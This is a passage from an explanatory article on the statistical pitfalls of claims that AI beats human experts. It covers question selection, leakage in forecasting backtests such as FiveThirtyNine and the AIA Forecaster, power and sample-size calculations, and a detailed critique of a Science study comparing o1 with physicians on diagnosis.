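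Published teaching cases, such as the 304 journal cases in Microsoft's study, are unrepresentative in another way. Each has one confirmed diagnosis, usually an instructive one. Patients who recover without a diagnosis, or who turn out to have nothing wrong with them, seldom appear. If 80 of 100 published cases are rare diseases, an AI that names a rare disease whenever one fits the symptoms will easily beat a doctor who names the most common disease that fits. The doctor will do better in a clinic where 5 of every 100 patients with the same symptoms have a rare disease. Doctors can adjust if they know that the cases come from a journal, so researchers should report what they told the doctors. Microsoft's results fit this pattern, since physicians did much better on emergency department records than on journal cases, though the records may also have been easier for other reasons.

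Contamination occurs when an AI's training data includes the test questions and their answers. If the AI remembers the answers to 25 of 100 questions and gets 60% of the rest right, it scores 25 + 45 = 70. An expert who scores 64 on the same test would be better than the AI at questions that neither has seen. In July 2026 NIST announced a programme that tests models on datasets that developers cannot access, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Keeping the datasets secret prevents contamination but makes it harder for outsiders to check the questions for other kinds of bias.

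Researchers sometimes drop faulty questions after seeing the results. This is reasonable if they look for faults in every question, but often they look only where the AI's answer surprised them. Suppose they review the AI's 30 errors on the invented test and drop 6 ambiguous questions, 3 of which the expert had got right. The AI now has 70 of 94 (74%) and the expert 61 of 94 (65%), so the lead has grown from 6 points to nearly 10. Some of the 70 questions the AI got right were probably ambiguous too, but nobody checked them. To avoid this, reviewers can check all the questions without knowing who got them right, and researchers can report the scores with and without the dropped questions.

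The mix of topics can decide who wins a close comparison, even if every question is sound. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) looks at ForecastBench, a public benchmark that compares AI forecasts with people's. Of its 6,402 questions, about two thirds came from data series, and half came from a single database of armed conflicts. The conflict questions follow two templates. One is whether a country will have more events of a given type in the next 30 days than in an average month of the past year. A forecaster can do well on these questions by looking up past values and extrapolating.

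Good Judgment makes a similar complaint about the remaining questions, which come from forecasting platforms. Its example is "Will July 2026 be the warmest July on record?", which also depends largely on data. It would prefer questions from people who have decisions to make. The objection matters when the AI and the experts have similar scores. Suppose an AI's Brier score is 0.02 better than the experts' on data questions and 0.02 worse on questions that call for judgment. The AI leads by about 0.007 if two thirds of the questions are data questions, and trails by the same amount if one third are. That 0.007 is larger than the AI's lead in either of the forecasting claims discussed below.

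The Brier score also gives some questions more influence than others. Paleka and colleagues describe a test in which 50 questions are about events with a 50% chance and 50 are about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts all the rare events perfectly but says 50% for the rest scores 0.125. A forecaster who does somewhat better on the even-odds questions, averaging 0.15, and says 5% for every rare event gets a better score of about 0.10. A government that wants warnings of rare disasters might well prefer the first forecaster.

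### Testing on events that have already happened

A forecast cannot be scored until its outcome is known, which can take months or years. Many researchers therefore use backtesting, in which they ask a system about events whose outcomes are already known and try to restrict it to information from before the question date. Leakage occurs when information from after that date, such as the answer, reaches the system anyway.

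The choice of questions can give away the answers. In 2021 it made sense to ask whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. Paleka and colleagues point out that a system tested on this question in 2025, with access to the date, can deduce that the answer is no, because nobody could have confirmed a yes before 2026, when she would have turned 100. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and at least 10% in another could be answered without forecasting for similar reasons.

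Questions that researchers write afterwards from news reports can be even easier to guess, since newspapers mostly cover things that happened. One such question was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Hardly anyone would have thought to ask this beforehand, so the answer is almost certainly yes. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on questions from the same dataset and gave it no news. It answered up to 80% of four-option multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 25% for random guessing.

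Search engines also leak information about later events, even when researchers restrict the dates. Publishers update pages without changing the publication date, and an old article may sit next to a sidebar with current headlines. The ranking of results is harder to fix, because it may reflect later events even when every page listed is old. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and allowed only pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the Covid-19 pandemic.

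Finally, a model may know about events after its official training cutoff, the date when its training data supposedly end. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for a version of GPT-4o. When Paleka and colleagues told the model that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that month. They could not rule out a lucky guess, since newspapers in October had discussed a possible meeting. They recommend asking only about events at least a few months after the official cutoff or, more strictly, only about events after the model's release.

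### The FiveThirtyNine bot

In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a research organization, released a forecasting bot called FiveThirtyNine. The bot used GPT-4o to search for news articles, list reasons for and against an outcome, and estimate its probability. Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, backtested it on 177 questions from Metaculus and reported 87.7% accuracy, plus or minus 1.4, against 87.0% for the Metaculus crowd. They described the bot as roughly equal to crowds of experienced forecasters, and called it superhuman because they considered such crowds mostly superhuman.

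The bot had a better Brier score than the crowd only after Platt scaling, a statistical correction to its probabilities. FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* asked whether the bot would still have won if the crowd's forecasts had received the same correction. FutureSearch builds AI forecasting systems and disclosed that a simple superhuman bot would make much of its work obsolete. Its question is still fair, because only the bot's forecasts were corrected.

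The critics' other main objection was leakage. The researchers had limited the bot's searches to articles from before a certain date, but an article with an early date can contain later news. One of their example questions was whether Israel would attack Iran before May 2024. In a Google search for "Israel attack on Iran", limited to before October 2023, the first result was an article dated 2022 that included news from April 2024. The bot also had a filter for articles that obviously contained later information, but Paleka and colleagues think such filters miss some leaks.

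Danny Halawi, who had led development of an earlier forecasting system, then ran the bot's code on 324 other questions, all opened after November 2023. The bot's Brier score was 0.195 and the crowd's was 0.141. Halawi also noted that GPT-4o knew who had become Speaker of the US House of Representatives in late October 2023, which was the subject of a question in the Metaculus data.

Halawi published this informal replication in a social media thread, but chance probably does not explain a gap of 0.054 on 324 questions. For the gap to be within two standard errors of zero, the difference between the bot's score and the crowd's would need a standard deviation of about 0.5 from question to question, which is implausibly large. The replication does not prove that leakage caused the original result. The crowd scored 0.095 on the first set and 0.141 on the second, so the new questions were probably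 harder, and the bot may be worse than the crowd at hard questions. The announcement did not explain how the researchers chose the 177 questions. FutureSearch argues that a claim of superhuman forecasting needs a large number of randomly selected questions, which would have prevented this dispute.

### The AIA Forecaster

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), from the investment firm Bridgewater, makes a more careful claim. It describes a system in which ten AI agents search the news and make independent forecasts. A supervisor agent then does further research where the ten disagree. Finally, Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds of the forecast by √3, which turns 70% into 81%. This step corrects for language models' tendency to give forecasts too close to 50%, such as 60% when 85% would be right.

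The table gives the Brier scores of the system and its comparators on five sets of questions. Lower scores are better.

| Questions | Number | AIA Forecaster | Comparator | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, original set | 498 | 0.1076 | Superforecasters, 0.1110 | 0.15 |
| ForecastBench, updated set | 602 | 0.1099 | Superforecasters, 0.1152 | 0.09 |
| Market questions from the original set | 76 | 0.0753 | Superforecasters, 0.0740 | 0.43 |
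| Heavily traded markets, backtested | 1,610 | 0.1258 | Market price, 0.1106 | 0.06 |
| Heavily traded markets, live | 64 | 0.1002 | Market price, 0.1111 | Not reported |

Others usually quote the comparison from the original set alone, 0.108 against 0.111. The updated set is a later snapshot of the same benchmark, so it is not fully independent confirmation. The difference was not statistically significant on either set. Alur and colleagues accurately describe the system as "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters, but in their abstract they call its performance "equal to human superforecasters", a claim that requires more evidence.

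The result also depends on which questions are asked. The superforecasters were slightly ahead on the 76 questions from prediction markets, even though the system had the market prices in its prompt. The system's lead on the original set therefore came from the other 422 questions, which are mostly about data series. With only 76 market questions, the superforecasters' small lead could easily be chance. But Alur and colleagues themselves considered some ForecastBench questions, such as those about chess players' ratings, irrelevant to policy or economics. They built a harder set from heavily traded markets in politics, economics and technology, and the system did worse than the market price on that set. Its 1,610 questions come from only 322 markets, with five forecast dates for each, so they provide less information than 1,610 separate questions would.

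Like FiveThirtyNine, the system needed rescaling to get ahead. Without rescaling, versions of it scored between 0.1125 and 0.1140 on the original set, slightly worse than the superforecasters' 0.1110. But Alur and colleagues also rescaled the superforecasters' forecasts, the check FutureSearch had asked for, and the AI stayed ahead even with the setting that suited the superforecasters best.

They also measured leakage, which few others had done. In one case they asked a search tool about a company's shares as of July 2024, and it returned the price from July 2025, taken from a live display on a web page. They had a language model check the search results for leaks, then checked 502 of its verdicts by hand and found 25 leaks, 9 of which the model had missed. They estimated that about 1.65% of all search results contained leaks. In a version of the system without the supervisor and the rescaling,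 removing every flagged item raised the Brier score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161, and replacing the forecast with 50% on every question that had five or more flags raised it to 0.1166. Neither check accounts for leaks that the model did not flag, but both suggest that the effect was small.

The effect was much larger with a different language model. When Alur and colleagues used OpenAI's open-weight model OSS-120b in their system, it scored 0.1076 on the harder set and appeared to be the best model they had tested. But 17% of its news searches had leaked, affecting 57% of the questions, so they dismissed the score as illusory. A leakage rate measured for one AI therefore can't be assumed to hold for another, even if both use the same search tools.

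The training data of the system's main model, OpenAI's o3, may also have included some of the outcomes. Alur and colleagues give the model's training cutoff as May 2024 in one place and October 2023 in another. The ForecastBench questions began resolving in late July 2024, only about two months after the later cutoff, which is less than the "few months" that Paleka and colleagues recommend.

### How much a leak is worth

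An average leakage rate can be misleading because some leaks matter much more than others. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model a leak as something that pulls the forecast part of the way towards the outcome. (Stadie also worked on the AIA Forecaster.) If the pull covers a share *w* of the distance, then

reduction in Brier score = honest Brier score × *w* × (2 − *w*)

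Suppose an event happened, and without a leak the system would have given it a 40% chance, for a Brier score of 0.36. A leak that moves the forecast halfway to the outcome raises it to 70% and lowers the score to 0.09. That reduction of 0.27 is three quarters of what the system would have gained from knowing the answer. If the forecast without the leak had been 95%, a leak could have improved the score by almost nothing. Leaks therefore improve a score most when the outcome was a surprise, and a vague hint can produce most of the improvement that knowing the answer would.

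Leaks of this size on 1.65% of questions would lower the average Brier score by 0.0165 × 0.27 = 0.0045, which is more than the AIA Forecaster's lead of 0.0034 on the original set. This calculation is only an illustration, because the 1.65% is a share of search results, not questions, and the researchers' own checks found an effect below 0.001. Leakage probably explains little of the system's score, but even a small effect could explain a lead this small.

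Researchers often check for leakage by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie show that this check does not work. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after the cutoff, so the models could not have memorized the answers. Relative to the crowd, four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions, by up to 0.061. A model legitimately knows more about the period close to its cutoff, and this produces the same pattern as leakage. Equal scores before and after the cutoff do not rule out leakage either. Zhang and Stadie prove that, without further assumptions, scores alone put almost no limit on how much leakage could have improved them. If the average Brier score before the cutoff is 0.10, the score without leakage could be anything from 0.10 to 1.

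Zhang and Stadie address this problem by using outside information. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, so a sudden jump in errors exactly at the training cutoff suggests memorized answers. Researchers can also compare the model with a similar one whose training ended before the events in question. With these methods, Zhang and Stadie found one clear sign of leakage in leading models. They found no significant leakage at the cutoffs they tested in five models that the usual check would have flagged. These results are encouraging for backtests, but they cover only what models remember from training, not what they find by searching.

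*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) offers some reassuring evidence about leakage through searching. Lu gave language models short news summaries. Lu collected the news for 334 questions retrospectively, with a date limit, and for another 130 on the day each question opened, when nothing could leak. The models' scores did not differ significantly between the two sets. But judging by Lu's reported standard errors, the 95% interval for o3's difference would extend about 0.04 in each direction, so the comparison could have missed leakage worth ten times the AIA Forecaster's lead.

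### What live questions fix

If nobody knows the outcome when the AI makes its forecast, the outcome cannot leak through search results or training data. The AI systems in the 2026 Metaculus and ForecastBench comparisons described above answered live questions, so leakage cannot explain how close they came to the best human forecasters. Medical studies can do the same by testing the AI on new patients before anyone has diagnosed them.

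Live testing does not improve the mix of questions, and scoring early can make it worse. Alur and colleagues collected live forecasts between 15 and 21 August 2025 and scored the 64 markets that had closed by 26 August, so they scored only questions that were answered quickly. A market on whether an event will happen before December can close in August only if the event happens, so scoring early also favours forecasters who lean towards yes. The researchers could not statistically distinguish the system from the market on the 64 questions, and they did not compare it with superforecasters. They also had 1,750 forecasts on markets that were still open, but could score these only by their closeness to the market price, which rewards agreement with the market rather than accuracy.

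The recorded answers to live questions can also be wrong. Paleka and colleagues note that the betting site Polymarket has repeatedly settled questions in mistaken or controversial ways, and that automated methods settled 1% to 5% of questions incorrectly in one study. When scores differ by only a few thousandths of a Brier point, a handful of such errors on confident forecasts can change the ranking.

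A hundred live questions may not be a hundred separate tests, because many of the answers can depend on the same event. For example, many questions about American politics in 2025 depended on who won the 2024 election. A system that had assumed the right winner would have scored very well on all of them, while one that had acknowledged the uncertainty and put the odds near 50% would have had mediocre scores. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods so that no single event dominates the result. Backtesting over several periods takes little extra time, but a live test that spans several elections takes years, and developers will have replaced the AI by then.

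## How many cases, experts and repeated runs are enough

A comparison can have well-chosen experts and fair questions and still be too small to support its conclusion. The invented test of 100 questions would detect a true 6-point lead only about one time in five. Researchers can calculate beforehand how many questions they need from the size of the lead they want to detect and a rough estimate of how much results will vary between questions.

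### The number of cases

In a paired comparison, each question is scored 1 if only the AI is right, −1 if only the expert is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. The AI's lead is the average of these scores, and its standard error is their standard deviation (SD) divided by √*n*, where *n* is the number of questions. The lead is statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors above zero.

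Suppose the AI's true lead is exactly 1.96 standard errors. Half the time the observed lead will be smaller than that, so the study has a power of only 50%. For a power of 80%, the true lead has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 SDs below its middle. Therefore

difference to detect = (1.96 + 0.84) × SD / √*n*

and solving for *n* gives

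*n* = ((z for significance + z for power) × SD of the differences / difference to detect)²

In the invented test, the AI and the expert disagreed on 26 of 100 questions, and the AI led by 6 points. The SD of the differences is √(0.26 − 0.06²) = 0.506, so

*n* = (2.80 × 0.506 / 0.06)² ≈ 560

For a power of 90%, 1.28 replaces 0.84 and the number of questions needed rises to about 750. Without pairing, the SD would be 0.66, and the AI and the expert would each have to answer about 960 questions. The size of the lead matters most, because the formula squares it. A lead of 12 points takes about 130 questions to detect, while a lead of 3 points takes about 2,260.

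The formula works for Brier scores too. In the earlier example, the forecaster who knew the exact odds gained an average of 0.01 per question, with an SD of 0.08, on a rival who was always off by ten percentage points. Detecting that gain takes about 500 questions. If the results in Bridgewater's test of its AIA Forecaster varied as much, detecting a lead of 0.0034 over the superforecasters would take about 4,300 questions, but the test had 498.

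Both inputs are easy to get wrong. If the AI and the expert disagree on 40% of questions instead of 26%, the study needs about 860 questions instead of 560. For the lead, it is safer to enter the margin, the smallest lead that matters, than the lead an earlier, smaller study found. A study that can detect the margin can also detect any larger lead. Small studies that find a significant lead tend to exaggerate it, and relying on an exaggerated lead would make the new study too small as well.

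### Cases that are not independent

The formula treats each question as a separate piece of evidence. If the questions come in groups of *m*, for example *m* questions about each patient, and the differences within a group have a correlation of ρ, then

effective number of questions = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

With ten questions about each of ten patients and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 3.7, so the 100 questions provide about as much information as 27 independent ones. A study that needs 560 independent questions would need about 2,070 questions grouped this way, from 207 patients. Bridgewater's harder test set had 1,610 forecasts, five on each of 322 markets. They would be equivalent to about 540 independent forecasts if the correlation were 0.5, and to only 322 if all five forecasts on a market always did equally well.

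Here ρ is the correlation between the differences in AI and expert scores on questions about the same patient, and pairing often lowers it. If a patient is hard to diagnose for both the AI and the expert, both scores fall and the difference between them may not change. Researchers can analyse such data correctly without knowing ρ by averaging the differences for each patient, then calculating the standard error from those averages. When planning a study, it is usually better to add patients than to ask more questions about each one.

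### The number of experts

More cases reduce only part of the error. The result also depends on which experts took part, who graded the answers, and what the AI happened to answer that day. If these influences are independent of each other, their variances add up:

standard error² = C² / cases + E² / experts + G² / graders + R² / (cases × runs)

C, E, G and R are all standard deviations. C measures how much the true difference between the AI and the experts varies from case to case, and E measures how much true accuracy varies from expert to expert. G measures how much graders vary in how strongly they favour one side, and R measures how much the AI's score varies when it answers the same case repeatedly.

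Suppose the true accuracy of specialists in internal medicine varies with an SD of 8 percentage points. If a study tests two of them, chosen at random, its estimate of the specialists' average accuracy has a standard error of at least 8/√2 = 5.7 points, however many cases the two work through. With a million cases, the researchers would know almost exactly how good those two doctors are, but they still wouldn't know how good such specialists are in general. The AI's observed lead would have to be about 11 points for the 95% interval to exclude zero. For the study to have 80% power, the AI's true lead would have to be about 16 points.

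The table gives the number of cases needed to detect a 10-point lead with 80% power. It assumes that experts vary with an SD of 8 points and that the differences vary from case to case with an SD of 50 points, about the same as in the invented test. It leaves out the graders.

| Experts | Standard error from the experts alone | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.7 points | No number is enough |
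| 5 | 3.6 points | No number is enough |
| 6 | 3.3 points | About 1,200 |
| 10 | 2.5 points | About 390 |
| 20 | 1.8 points | About 260 |
| 50 | 1.1 points | About 220 |

Increasing the panel from six experts to ten reduces the number of cases needed by about 800, but increasing it from 20 to 50 reduces the number by only about 40. The table understates the cases needed for small panels, because it assumes that the researchers know the SD of 8 points in advance. If they estimate it from the panel, the multiplier for a 95% interval rises from 1.96 to about 2.3 for ten experts and to 12.7 for two.

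The error from sampling experts disappears if the claim is only about the experts tested. A clinic that employs two radiologists and wants to know whether a program beats those two needs enough scans but no additional radiologists. Most published claims are about a whole profession, though, so the number of experts matters as much as the number of cases.

### What radiologists do

Radiologists faced this problem long before language models existed, because two of them can read the same scan differently. Their usual solution is the multi-reader, multi-case study, in which several radiologists, called readers, interpret the same set of scans. In a test of a program that marks suspicious spots, for example, each reader interprets every scan with the program and without it. The analysis separates three kinds of variation: scans differ in difficulty, readers differ in skill, and some readers have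 trouble with scans that their colleagues find easy. It treats both the readers and the scans as samples, so the conclusion applies to new readers and new scans.

When an AI works alone, only the human side of the comparison has reader variation, but that variation is as large as before. The same design and analysis therefore suit a test of AI against doctors, lawyers or forecasters.

A study can use more readers for the same number of readings if each reader reads only some of the cases. With 200 cases, 10 readers who read all of them produce 2,000 readings, and so do 40 readers who read 50 each. Ten people read each case in both designs, but with an SD of 8 points between readers, the standard error from the readers falls from 2.5 points with 10 readers to 1.3 with 40. But 50 cases are too few to judge an individual reader, with a standard error of up to 7 points, so we cannot tell from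 the 40-reader design whether the AI would beat the best reader.

### Six experiments with one model

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, a medical study by Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, appeared in *Science* on 30 April 2026, after a preprint in December 2024 and a revision in June 2025. Five of its six experiments tested OpenAI's o1-preview on written cases, and the sixth tested the successor model, o1, on the records of real emergency patients. The numbers of cases and experts vary widely between the experiments.

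| Experiment | Cases | Human comparator | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing published hospital cases | 143 | Physicians from an earlier study, on 101 of the cases | Correct diagnosis on the AI's list in 78.3% of cases; AI ahead of the physicians |
| Writing up the reasoning on virtual patients | 20 | Attending (senior) and resident (trainee) physicians from an earlier study | Perfect scores on 78 of 80 write-ups for the AI, 28 of 80 for attending physicians, 16 of 72 for residents |
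| Managing treatment | 5 | 92 physicians from an earlier study, half of them with GPT-4 | AI 48.4 points ahead of physicians without GPT-4 (95% interval 38.3 to 58.5) |
| Diagnosing unpublished vignettes | 6 | 50 physicians from an earlier study, half of them with GPT-4 | AI 20.2 points ahead of physicians without GPT-4 (−0.4 to 40.9) |
| Estimating the probability of a disease | 5 | 553 practitioners from an earlier study | AI's estimates varied less; accuracy depended on the case |
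| Diagnosing emergency patients | 76 | 2 attending physicians, tested alongside the AI | At triage, AI right or nearly right in 67.1% of cases, physicians in 55.3% and 50.0% |

The probability experiment had 553 practitioners, so the choice of experts adds almost no error, but it had only five cases. For a patient who might have reduced blood flow to the heart, the preprint reports that the AI's estimates after a positive test were off by an average of 6 percentage points and the practitioners' by 56. For a possible urinary tract infection, the AI was off by 78 points and the practitioners by 62. One or two more cases like the infection case could have changed the overall result considerably, and adding practitioners would not have reduced that risk.

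The management experiment also has only five cases, but the AI's lead is so large that the interval stays far from zero. The lead estimated with a mixed-effects model is 48.4 points, lower than the 55-point gap most people quote between the two medians, 89% and 34%. (In the preprint, the AI's median was 86%.) One of allenlimd's objections to the study is that most of the historical controls had answered "different cases". That is wrong for this experiment, in which the AI and the physicians answered the same five cases.

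There are enough published hospital cases to give o1-preview a fairly precise score, but too few to check reliably whether it had memorized some of them. Brodeur and colleagues tested for memorization by comparing cases from before and after the end of its training data. The AI got 79.8% of the earlier cases and 73.5% of the later ones right, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.59). In comments collected by the Science Media Centre, the AI researcher Gustavo Carneiro said that this makes contamination unlikely but doesn't rule it out. The result is weaker evidence than he suggests, because the percentages imply only 109 earlier and 34 later cases, which gives a 95% interval for the difference of about −10 to 23 points. A check of this size would reliably detect memorization only if it had raised the score on the earlier cases by about 24 points.

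### Graders, blinding and repeated runs

Two physicians graded the AI's answers in each of the experiments that needed graders. Researchers often measure how well graders agree with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when graders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. In another experiment on the published hospital cases, o1-preview chose the next diagnostic test. The two graders agreed on 87% of its choices, but kappa was only 0.26 because both gave most choices the top grade and would have agreed on about 82% by chance. For the other experiments, kappa ranged from 0.42 on the six vignettes to 0.89 on the write-ups for virtual patients. It was 0.51 for the emergency patients, where the graders gave identical grades to 54% of the answers. Some of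 those disagreements may have been harmless, since the two highest grades, 4 and 5, both counted as right or nearly right. According to the preprint, the graders settled their disagreements by discussion.

Random grading errors usually make a lead look smaller. If graders misjudge the same share *e* of right and wrong answers, the observed lead is the true lead times (1 − 2*e*). With 10% of grades wrong, a true lead of 12 points would look like 9.6. Errors that favour one side are worse because they can create a lead where there is none. Kappa does not detect these errors if both graders make them.

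The scoring scheme can also favour one side. allenlimd describes a patient with Crohn's disease for whom o1-preview proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy. The graders rated the plan "helpful", one step below the top grade, because the scheme had no deductions for unnecessary tests. On the 101 published cases that physicians had also diagnosed, the AI's first suggestion was correct 66.3% of the time, and its first ten suggestions included the correct diagnosis 81.2% of the time. Giving credit for any of the ten therefore raised its score by about 15 percentage points.

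The emergency experiment limited each list to five diagnoses. To hide who had written each one, the researchers used software to put the lists in the same format and spell out abbreviations. According to the preprint, an emergency physician compared 100 of the reformatted lists with the originals and found one whose meaning had changed.

Brodeur and colleagues call this blinding successful. One grader answered "can't tell" for 83.6% of the lists and correctly identified the source of 15.2%. If both figures are shares of all the lists, this grader guessed on about 16% and was right more than nine times in ten. The other grader answered "can't tell" for 94.4% and was right on 3.1%, so those few guesses were not much better than chance. The blinding therefore worked for most lists, but the first grader may have recognized about 12 of the AI's 76 lists at triage. That could explain the AI's lead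 at triage only if the first grader scored most of those 12 too generously and the other grader then accepted those scores.

In the preprint, o1-preview answered each probability case 100 times and each management case three times, but each of the six vignettes only once. Suppose its score on a vignette varies from run to run with an SD of 10 points. A single run on each of six vignettes then contributes 10/√6 = 4.1 points to the standard error, and ten runs on each would contribute 1.3. The reported interval implies a total standard error of about 10.5 points, which ten runs would have reduced to about 9.8. If the lead had stayed at 20.2 points, the interval would have been about 1 to 39 instead of −0.4 to 40.9. In practice the lead would have changed too, but extra runs cost very little compared with physicians' time, so there was little reason to stop at one.

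### Why the triage percentages are not enough

In the emergency experiment, o1, another AI model and two attending specialists in internal medicine received the same records from three stages of care: triage on arrival, examination by an emergency physician, and admission to a ward or intensive care. At triage, o1 was right about 51 of 76 patients (67.1%), and the physicians were right about 42 (55.3%) and 38 (50.0%). Whether o1's nine-patient lead over the better physician is significant depends, as in the invented test, on how often only one of them was right. Every row of the table fits o1's 67.1% and that physician's 55.3%.

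| Only o1 right | Only the physician right | Both right | Both wrong | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 42 | 25 | 0.004 |
| 11 | 2 | 40 | 23 | 0.02 |
| 13 | 4 | 38 | 21 | 0.049 |
| 21 | 12 | 30 | 13 | 0.16 |
| 34 | 25 | 17 | 0 | 0.30 |

The first and last rows show the most extreme splits possible. o1's nine-patient lead over one physician is significant only if the two disagreed on no more than 17 of the 76 patients. Its 13-patient lead over the other physician would be significant with up to about 37 disagreements.

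The main article does not give this split for the emergency patients. It does give one for two AI models on 70 of the published hospital cases, where o1-preview did better than GPT-4 on 17, worse on 5 and equally well on 48. Readers can calculate a p-value of about 0.02 from these counts. Four such counts for each physician and stage would let them do the same for the emergency patients without revealing anything about an individual patient.

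Brodeur and colleagues tested significance with a mixed-effects logistic regression, a type of model that NIST recommends for AI tests. They found significant differences between o1 and the physicians at triage and after the emergency physician's examination, but not at admission. At admission, o1 diagnosed 62 patients correctly and the two physicians diagnosed 60 and 53, so o1 was still nine patients ahead of one physician without the lead being significant.

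The significant results concern these two physicians. They differed by 9.2 points both after the examination and at admission, which suggests an SD of about 6.5 points between physicians. But with only two people, the 95% interval for that SD runs from about 3 points to more than 200, so the experiment provides almost no information about how much such specialists differ.

If the true accuracy of internal medicine specialists varies with an SD of 8 points, sampling only two of them gives a standard error of 5.7 points. The sample of 76 cases adds about the same amount, for a combined standard error of 8.1 points. At triage, o1 led the average of the two physicians by 14.5 points, so the interval for its lead over internal medicine specialists in general would be about −1 to 30 points. This calculation is rough and assumes the SD, but it shows that o1's lead over the profession is much less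 certain than its lead over these two doctors.

The researchers could have got a more precise estimate from the same amount of physician work. Two physicians assessed 76 patients each, making 152 assessments in total, and 19 physicians with eight patients each would have made the same number. The standard error from the choice of experts would have fallen from 5.7 points to 1.8, and a lead of 14.5 points would have had an interval of about 3 to 26. Finding 19 physicians is harder than finding two, but each would have had far less to do.

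The number of patients also changed between versions, from 79 in the preprint to 76 in *Science*. After the emergency physician's examination, o1 was right or nearly right on 55 patients in both versions, so its score rose from 69.6% to 72.4%. Its lead over the better physician grew from seven patients to eight. A change this small can decide whether a result of this size is significant. The hospital admitted all of these patients, so the result does not cover those whom emergency doctors examine and send home.

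### "Superhuman"

The preprint's title began with "Superhuman performance", and its abstract said that the AI had displayed "superhuman diagnostic and reasoning abilities" in all experiments. The experiment with six vignettes did not support that claim, because neither the AI's lead of 20.2 points over physicians with conventional resources (p = 0.055) nor its lead of 18.6 points over physicians with GPT-4 (p = 0.076) was statistically significant. With a standard error of about 10.5 points, the experiment could reliably detect only leads of about 30 points or more. If all of that error had shrunk as cases were added, about 13 vignettes would have been enough to reliably detect a 20-point lead. But the physicians' answers came from an earlier study, so the researchers could not add vignettes without testing physicians again.

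The published title dropped "superhuman" and begins with "Performance". The abstract now says the AI outperformed the physicians in all experiments, which is still too strong. According to the results section, the AI "performed comparably" to the physicians on the six vignettes, and the discussion lists these vignettes among the tasks on which the AI was not clearly better than earlier models.

allenlimd makes the opposite mistake. The response counts the vignettes among the tests in which the AI's advantage was "small or absent", and takes this as a sign that the AI does less well when a test measures focused judgment. An estimated lead of 20 points is not small. The experiment was too small to rule out a lead of zero, but it was also too small to rule out a lead of 40.

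### How the authors and other experts read the results

The researchers have defended a narrower claim than the one in their first abstract. In an interview for Narang (2026), *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, senior author Adam Rodman said the study's basic claim is that the AI's diagnostic performance holds up with real clinical data and is not an artifact of written vignettes. The emergency experiment supports this fairly well even with only two physicians, because the claim is mainly about the AI. o1's 67.1% at triage has a 95% interval of about 57% to 78%, which doesn't depend on the choice of physicians. Rodman added that good diagnoses do not mean that using the system would improve patients' care.

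In Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Outperformed Doctors at Diagnosing Real-World E.R. Patients in a New Study*, Rodman's colleague Thomas Buckley called the emergency test the "most important" of the six. He added that o1 was already very old by the field's standards, so newer models would probably do better. Arjun Manrai, another senior author, told Michigan Public that the findings do not support replacing doctors, "despite what some companies are likely to say".

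Outside experts mostly praised the methods. Aldo Faisal, who leads a project to build a rival medical AI, told the Science Media Centre that the evaluation was "exemplary", citing its many physician baselines, blinded comparisons and validated scoring schemes. But all of those baselines except the two physicians in the emergency experiment came from earlier studies. In Science Media Centre Spain's *An advanced AI model outperforms medical diagnosis in a study*, the radiologist Ignacio Miranda called the study high-quality but not definitive, partly because it did not closely examine critical errors.

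The sharpest criticism came from Kristen Panthagani, a doctor training in emergency medicine. *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* (youcanknowthings) objected to headlines about emergency doctors when the study had tested two specialists in internal medicine. By Panthagani's account, NPR and TechCrunch later changed their headlines. Panthagani also noted that the AI's lead was no longer significant at admission, when internal medicine normally takes over. allenlimd offers a different explanation, that the AI's advantage shrinks as more information becomes available. Both explanations fit the results because the relevant specialty and the amount of information changed together. Testing emergency physicians at all three stages would help distinguish between the explanations. If the AI's lead shrank just as much against these physicians, the results would favor allenlimd's explanation.

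Panthagani's other objection is that an emergency doctor's first aim is to find whatever could kill the patient. Someone with chest pain may have heartburn, but the doctor's list will start with a heart attack. With only five places to fill, a cautious doctor may leave out the correct but harmless diagnosis and score worse than the AI. Panthagani would rather know how often each side misses a deadly condition. Brodeur and colleagues measured something similar on the virtual patients, where o1-preview's lists included a median of 92% of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. That was not significantly higher than the physicians' results. But the AI and the attending physicians gave only 18 answers each and the residents 16, so the comparison could easily have missed a substantial difference in either direction.

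Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield told the Science Media Centre that the study gives no analysis of where or for whom the AI fails. The AI's errors might be concentrated among elderly patients, for instance, or among those who don't speak English. The study's 76 patients are too few to find out. If 15 of them belonged to such a group, the AI's accuracy for that group would have a standard error of about 12 points. To estimate that accuracy to within 5 points, researchers would need about 340 patients from each group.

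## Better, equal, or not distinguishable

In the invented test, the 95% interval for the AI's 6-point lead ran from −4 to 16, so the test does not show that the AI is better. Claiming that the AI and the expert are equal, as many writers would, requires separate evidence, because the results also fit an AI that is 16 points better.

### Where the interval lies

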